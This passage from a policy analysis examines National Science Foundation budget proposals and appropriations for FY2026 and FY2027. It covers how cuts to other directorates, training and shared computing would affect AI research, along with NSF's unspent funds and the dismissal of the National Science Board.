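Most of the cuts to other fields would have come from the reduction in total funding rather than from protecting AI. The request would have cut overall funding for research and education by 61 percent. Raising AI to $655 million within that total would have increased the cut to everything else to 66 percent. Under the House bill, the same amount for AI would have increased the cut elsewhere from 24 to 26 percent.

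But AI research depends on those other fields, starting with the rest of computer science. New AI systems need advances in areas such as networking, data storage and software as well as in machine learning. The request would have left the computing directorate with $346 million, of which NSF labeled $285 million as AI. That leaves about $62 million for all its other work, 90 percent less than the $647 million in FY2024.

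The National Science Foundation's *Summary Tables* appear to show that the proposal would also have cut spending on shared computing and networks from $196.7 million to $83.3 million. NAIRR relies on these systems, so such a cut would have reduced what researchers got from the $25 million for the pilot. The new supercomputing facility in Texas would have offset some of this loss once it was running.

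In its request, NSF noted that the first products of AI and biotechnology to reach the market were designed proteins, and it attributed them to decades of investment in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Yet the request more than doubled AI spending in biology while cutting the biology directorate's total by 72 percent. Biologists would have had more money to apply AI but much less to collect the data used to train it. The directorate's support for shared resources, a category that includes instruments, field stations and museum collections, would have fallen from $60.9 million to $6 million.

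Cuts to training would take longer to show their effects. The request would have kept NSF's AI education spending at $35 million while cutting the education directorate by 75 percent. Many future AI researchers rely on general support, such as the Graduate Research Fellowships, which pay for graduate study across the sciences. The request included $127.3 million for the fellowships, less than half of what the Senate committee recommended. Companies might train some of the researchers NSF would no longer support, but they have less reason to pay for study unrelated to their own plans.

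The AI total is also a weak safeguard because NSF can count the same project toward both AI and another priority, such as biotechnology. Program managers short of money would have a reason to favor projects that qualify as AI, and applicants to describe their work that way. The total could then hold steady while research on AI itself declined.

These objections apply most strongly to the White House request. The House bill would have left NSF with almost twice as much for research and education, enough to protect AI without nearly eliminating the rest of computer science. But the committee did not require NSF to do either, since it set no minimum for AI or any directorate. If NSF had cut AI by the same proportion as everything else, its AI spending would have fallen to about $485 million.

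The 5 percent limit in the final agreement protects the surrounding research more than an order to prioritize AI could. But the limit applies only to whole directorates, so it does not directly protect the AI Institutes.

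## What has happened in the FY2027 round?

For FY2027, the White House proposed $3.96 billion for NSF, about 55 percent less than in FY2026. The House committee proposed $7.0 billion, the same amount it had proposed the year before, and Senate appropriators published a draft with about $8.83 billion. Congress had not agreed on a figure by 6 December 2026, five days before the stopgap law funding the agency was due to expire. NSF ended FY2026 with more than $1 billion unspent and cut several research directorates by more than Congress said it could.

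### The April request

The White House requested $3,409.5 million for research and education together, 58 percent less than in FY2026. It again wanted to fold STEM Education into the R&RA account, and it proposed closing the directorate for the social, behavioral and economic sciences.

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) presents AI as one of two "frontier initiatives," alongside quantum information science. It requests $655.2 million for AI, the same amount as the previous year's request. That would be 19 percent of the requested money for research and education, whereas the same amount would be 8 percent of that money in NSF's FY2026 budget. But the House Science Committee found that AI and the other priority fields would all get fewer dollars than in NSF's FY2025 spending plan, the latest with figures by topic.

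The White House (2026) also repeated its earlier request of $350 million for TIP. The same budget table lists TIP's FY2026 spending as $898 million, so the cut would be 61 percent. Widder puts the cut at 43 percent, which matches a comparison with TIP's $618 million in FY2024.

NSF expected the share of proposals it funds to fall from 18 percent to 7 percent. AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research* puts the number of new grants at about 2,100, a little over a third of the FY2025 number. The request did include $81.5 million to continue building the supercomputing facility in Texas that NAIRR users will need.

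### The House bill

The CJS subcommittee approved its bill 8 to 6 on 30 April, with every Republican in favor and every Democrat opposed (McKenzie, 2026). The full committee approved it 32 to 28 on 13 May and filed it two days later as H.R. 8845.

According to the House Appropriations Committee, the bill contains $77.341 billion in discretionary spending. That is $670 million less than Congress enacted for FY2026, but $517 million more than the subcommittee had for its FY2026 bill. None of the increase went to NSF. The table compares the two House bills with the FY2026 law and the FY2027 request, in millions of dollars.

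| | House bill, FY2026 | Law, FY2026 | Request, FY2027 | House bill, FY2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF total | 7,000.0 | 8,750.0 | 3,963.2 | 7,000.0 |
| R&RA and STEM Education together | 6,373.0 | 8,114.8 | 3,409.5 | 6,440.1 |
| Facilities construction | 251.0 | 251.0 | 173.0 | 174.0 |
| Staff and administration | 355.0 | 355.0 | 359.7 | 359.8 |

The committee gave research and education $67 million more than in its previous bill and construction $77 million less. Its figures for construction and administration were again very close to the White House's.

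The subcommittee also accepted the merger of the education account into R&RA for a second time, so the research cut again looks smaller than it is. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) shows R&RA falling by 10 percent, but the cut is $1,674.7 million, or 21 percent, when education is counted in both years. Research alone would lose 16 percent if NSF gave education the $427.7 million in the request, and 23 percent if NSF kept education at its FY2026 level.

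In the accompanying House Report 119-652, the instructions on AI and quantum research, TIP's partnerships and AI's effects on society closely follow the previous year's. The committee also praises NSF's recent AI investments and asks for more work on training. COSSA sees this language as part of a trend of steering NSF from basic science toward applications. COSSA's analysis gives no figure for NAIRR, for which the committee recommended $25 million in FY2026.

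The committee took no position on closing the social science directorate, even though it is interested in AI's effects on society. If the directorate closed, researchers who study those effects would lose one of their natural sources of NSF funding.

Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee said the bill "appropriately right-sizes federal agencies." The committee's Democrats called it a continuing attack on the country's scientific and economic competitiveness and objected to cuts at NASA and NIST as well as NSF.

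### The Senate draft

Senate appropriators released their bill on 12 November, nearly four months later in the year than in the previous round. Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) labels the text a draft "in preparation for markup" and leaves the bill and report numbers blank, so the committee published the bill before voting on it.

The draft would give NSF about $80 million (roughly 1 percent) more than in FY2026. The Senate bill contains $3.7 billion more in discretionary spending than the House bill, and NSF accounts for about half of the difference.

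*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority, lists AI among the fields that the money for NSF and NIST is meant to support. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee also promises funding for TIP's programs alongside NSF's core research.

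The Senate committee has responded more firmly than the House committee to the way NSF is handling its money. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an advocacy group's comparison, describes several differences:

- The Senate committee rejects the closure of the social science directorate.
- It criticizes the administration for ignoring the earlier limit on cuts to directorates.
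- It sets requirements for announcing funding opportunities on time.
- It tells NSF to keep using the overhead rates that universities had negotiated as of FY2024. These rates determine how much of a grant can pay for buildings and administration.

The group says the House committee's language is sparse by comparison and leaves more to NSF's discretion. None of the Senate provisions is specific to AI, but the limit on directorate cuts and the rules on timing would also apply to AI grants.

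### The December deadline and the next House

The stopgap runs out on 11 December. Extending it for the whole year would probably keep NSF near $8.75 billion and leave out the Senate's new instructions.

On 12 November, OMB Director Russell Vought and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy added to the competition for money by asking Congress for $30.1 billion to modernize air traffic control. Within five days, the request had grown to $50.1 billion, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation. A different subcommittee handles that spending, but party leaders have to fit it into the same year-end negotiations.

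H.R. 8845 expires with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, though negotiators can reuse its text in another bill. If they have not finished by then, the House elected in November will have to approve any final FY2027 agreement. The majority party in that House will chair the CJS subcommittee and write the first draft of the FY2028 bill. If Democrats win the majority, Grace Meng, the ranking member, would be in line to replace Hal Rogers as chair.

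### Did the FY2026 money reach the research programs?

NSF had left much of its FY2026 research funding uncommitted by the end of the year. AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) cites figures from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants, showing that NSF committed $6.4 billion to research awards in FY2026, down from $8.3 billion in FY2025. The number of awards fell from 10,937 in FY2024 to 8,647 in FY2025 and 6,218 in FY2026.

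Congress kept the R&RA account level that year, but NSF's research awards fell by $1.9 billion. The House committee had proposed cutting research and education by almost the same amount, $1.98 billion, and Congress had rejected the cut.

NSF can still use the FY2026 funds until 30 September 2027 because it has two years to spend its research appropriations. In August, OMB approved a plan that estimated the carryover at $1.7 billion, while the *New York Times* reported that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion. An NSF spokesperson told the newspaper that the agency had kept the funds for priorities "aligned with broader administration initiatives." *Nature* had earlier reported that about $1 billion was meant for the Grand Research Challenges, an initiative of the White House science office.

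The delay still harms research. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) quotes Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, as saying that fewer grants mean "fewer scientists doing less science." A laboratory that loses its graduate students while waiting for a decision may not be able to start the project when the money arrives.

The slowdown followed a year in which the government canceled thousands of grants from NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). NIH recovered better than NSF, spending its entire budget of about $34 billion for outside research in FY2026 despite a slow start. Noam Ross, Grant Witness's other co-founder, told AIP that such differences between agencies show how much the restrictions in appropriations bills matter.

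NSF also distributed the money differently than Congress had instructed. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compared the agency's FY2026 plan with FY2024, when the R&RA account had the same total. TIP's budget rose 46 percent, from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates together lost $860 million, or 16 percent. The social sciences lost 40 percent, biology 27 percent, geosciences 22 percent and engineering 17 percent.

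All six, including computing, lost more than the 5 percent that the FY2026 agreement allowed. About a third of the money they lost went to TIP, and most of the rest went to polar programs, administrative support and a budget line called Integrative Activities.

The administration had signaled the shift early. An April White House budget table listed $898 million for TIP in FY2026, about two months before the press reported the cuts to other directorates.

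The effect on AI is probably mixed. The award figures cover all fields, and NSF launched its regional computing hubs and chose an operator for NAIRR in 2026. But the computing directorate accounted for more than half of NSF's AI spending in FY2024, so a cut there puts ordinary AI grants at risk even if the best-known programs continue.

TIP's growth may not make up for that loss. By law, 41 percent of its FY2025 budget went to small businesses, as Widder notes, whereas about 80 percent of NSF's total funding goes to colleges and universities. TIP's new X-Labs would give each team a contract worth $10 million to $50 million a year, with payments tied to milestones. These could support ambitious AI projects, but they would be a poor substitute for a grant that lets a professor pay two students.

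### The missing board

Congress created NSF in 1950 with a director and a governing board, the National Science Board. The board approves major awards, sets policy and oversees large facilities. President Trump dismissed all 22 of its members on 25 April 2026. Three weeks earlier, NSF had asked Congress for $3.1 million to support the board's work and "ensure its independence."

Widder says that the seats were still empty in September and that NSF had lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in October the acting director and the chief of staff planned to leave by the end of the year.

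The House bill includes about $3 million for the National Science Board and the Senate draft about $5 million, but only the president can appoint the board's members. In the meantime, NSF is making spending decisions without the review by outside scientists and executives that the board was supposed to provide.

### The administration's case

On 22 July, the House Science Committee held a hearing on the FY2027 research budget with one witness, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. The committee's background paper lists the priorities that the administration calls a "Golden Age of Science." They include leadership in AI, quantum and nuclear technology, and a higher return on public research spending. The administration had defended its FY2026 request on similar grounds.

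The administration is also giving AI money and responsibilities to other agencies. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to link federal supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one AI platform. The stated aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The request would also raise AI spending at NIST by $17 million, to $73 million, with most of the increase going to testing advanced models. It would cut NIST's overall budget by 54 percent.

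NSF was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information science in FY2024, and the Genesis Mission was not designed to take over that role, although there is a reasonable argument for building a national AI platform around the Department of Energy's computers, which are some of the world's largest for research. The argument that NSF should concentrate on AI is also less convincing because the request would cut AI funding below its FY2025 level.

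### Have appropriators kept defending NSF?

Widder argued in September that NSF's standing in the executive branch had collapsed while the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it." His evidence on the executive branch is strong. It includes two requests to cut the agency by more than half, the choice of the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, and the dismissal of the board. He blames the dismissal partly on a 2012 decision to stop requiring Senate confirmation for board members. That change may have made it politically easier to dismiss the board, but confirmation alone does not stop a president from removing an official.

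His case for the appropriators rests mainly on January 2026, when Congress rejected the 57 percent cut. The case is weaker for the House committee alone, because it agreed to $8.75 billion that month but proposed $7.0 billion again in the spring, although it had more money to distribute than when it wrote its previous bill. Both House bills would have given NSF far more than the White House requested, but would still have cut its funding deeply.

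The committee may have meant $7.0 billion as an opening bid. Rogers knew from the previous year that the Senate would probably ask for more, so a low figure would have let him fund law enforcement in the House bill with little risk to NSF in the final one. If so, NSF was relying on the Senate to protect its funding.

Even the final appropriations have only partly protected NSF. Widder calculates that, after inflation, the FY2026 amount is almost exactly what NSF received in FY2006 and about 14 percent below its FY2020 peak. He also found in December that, although appropriators preserved the research account's total in FY2026, NSF's spending plan did not follow their nonbinding limit on directorate cuts.
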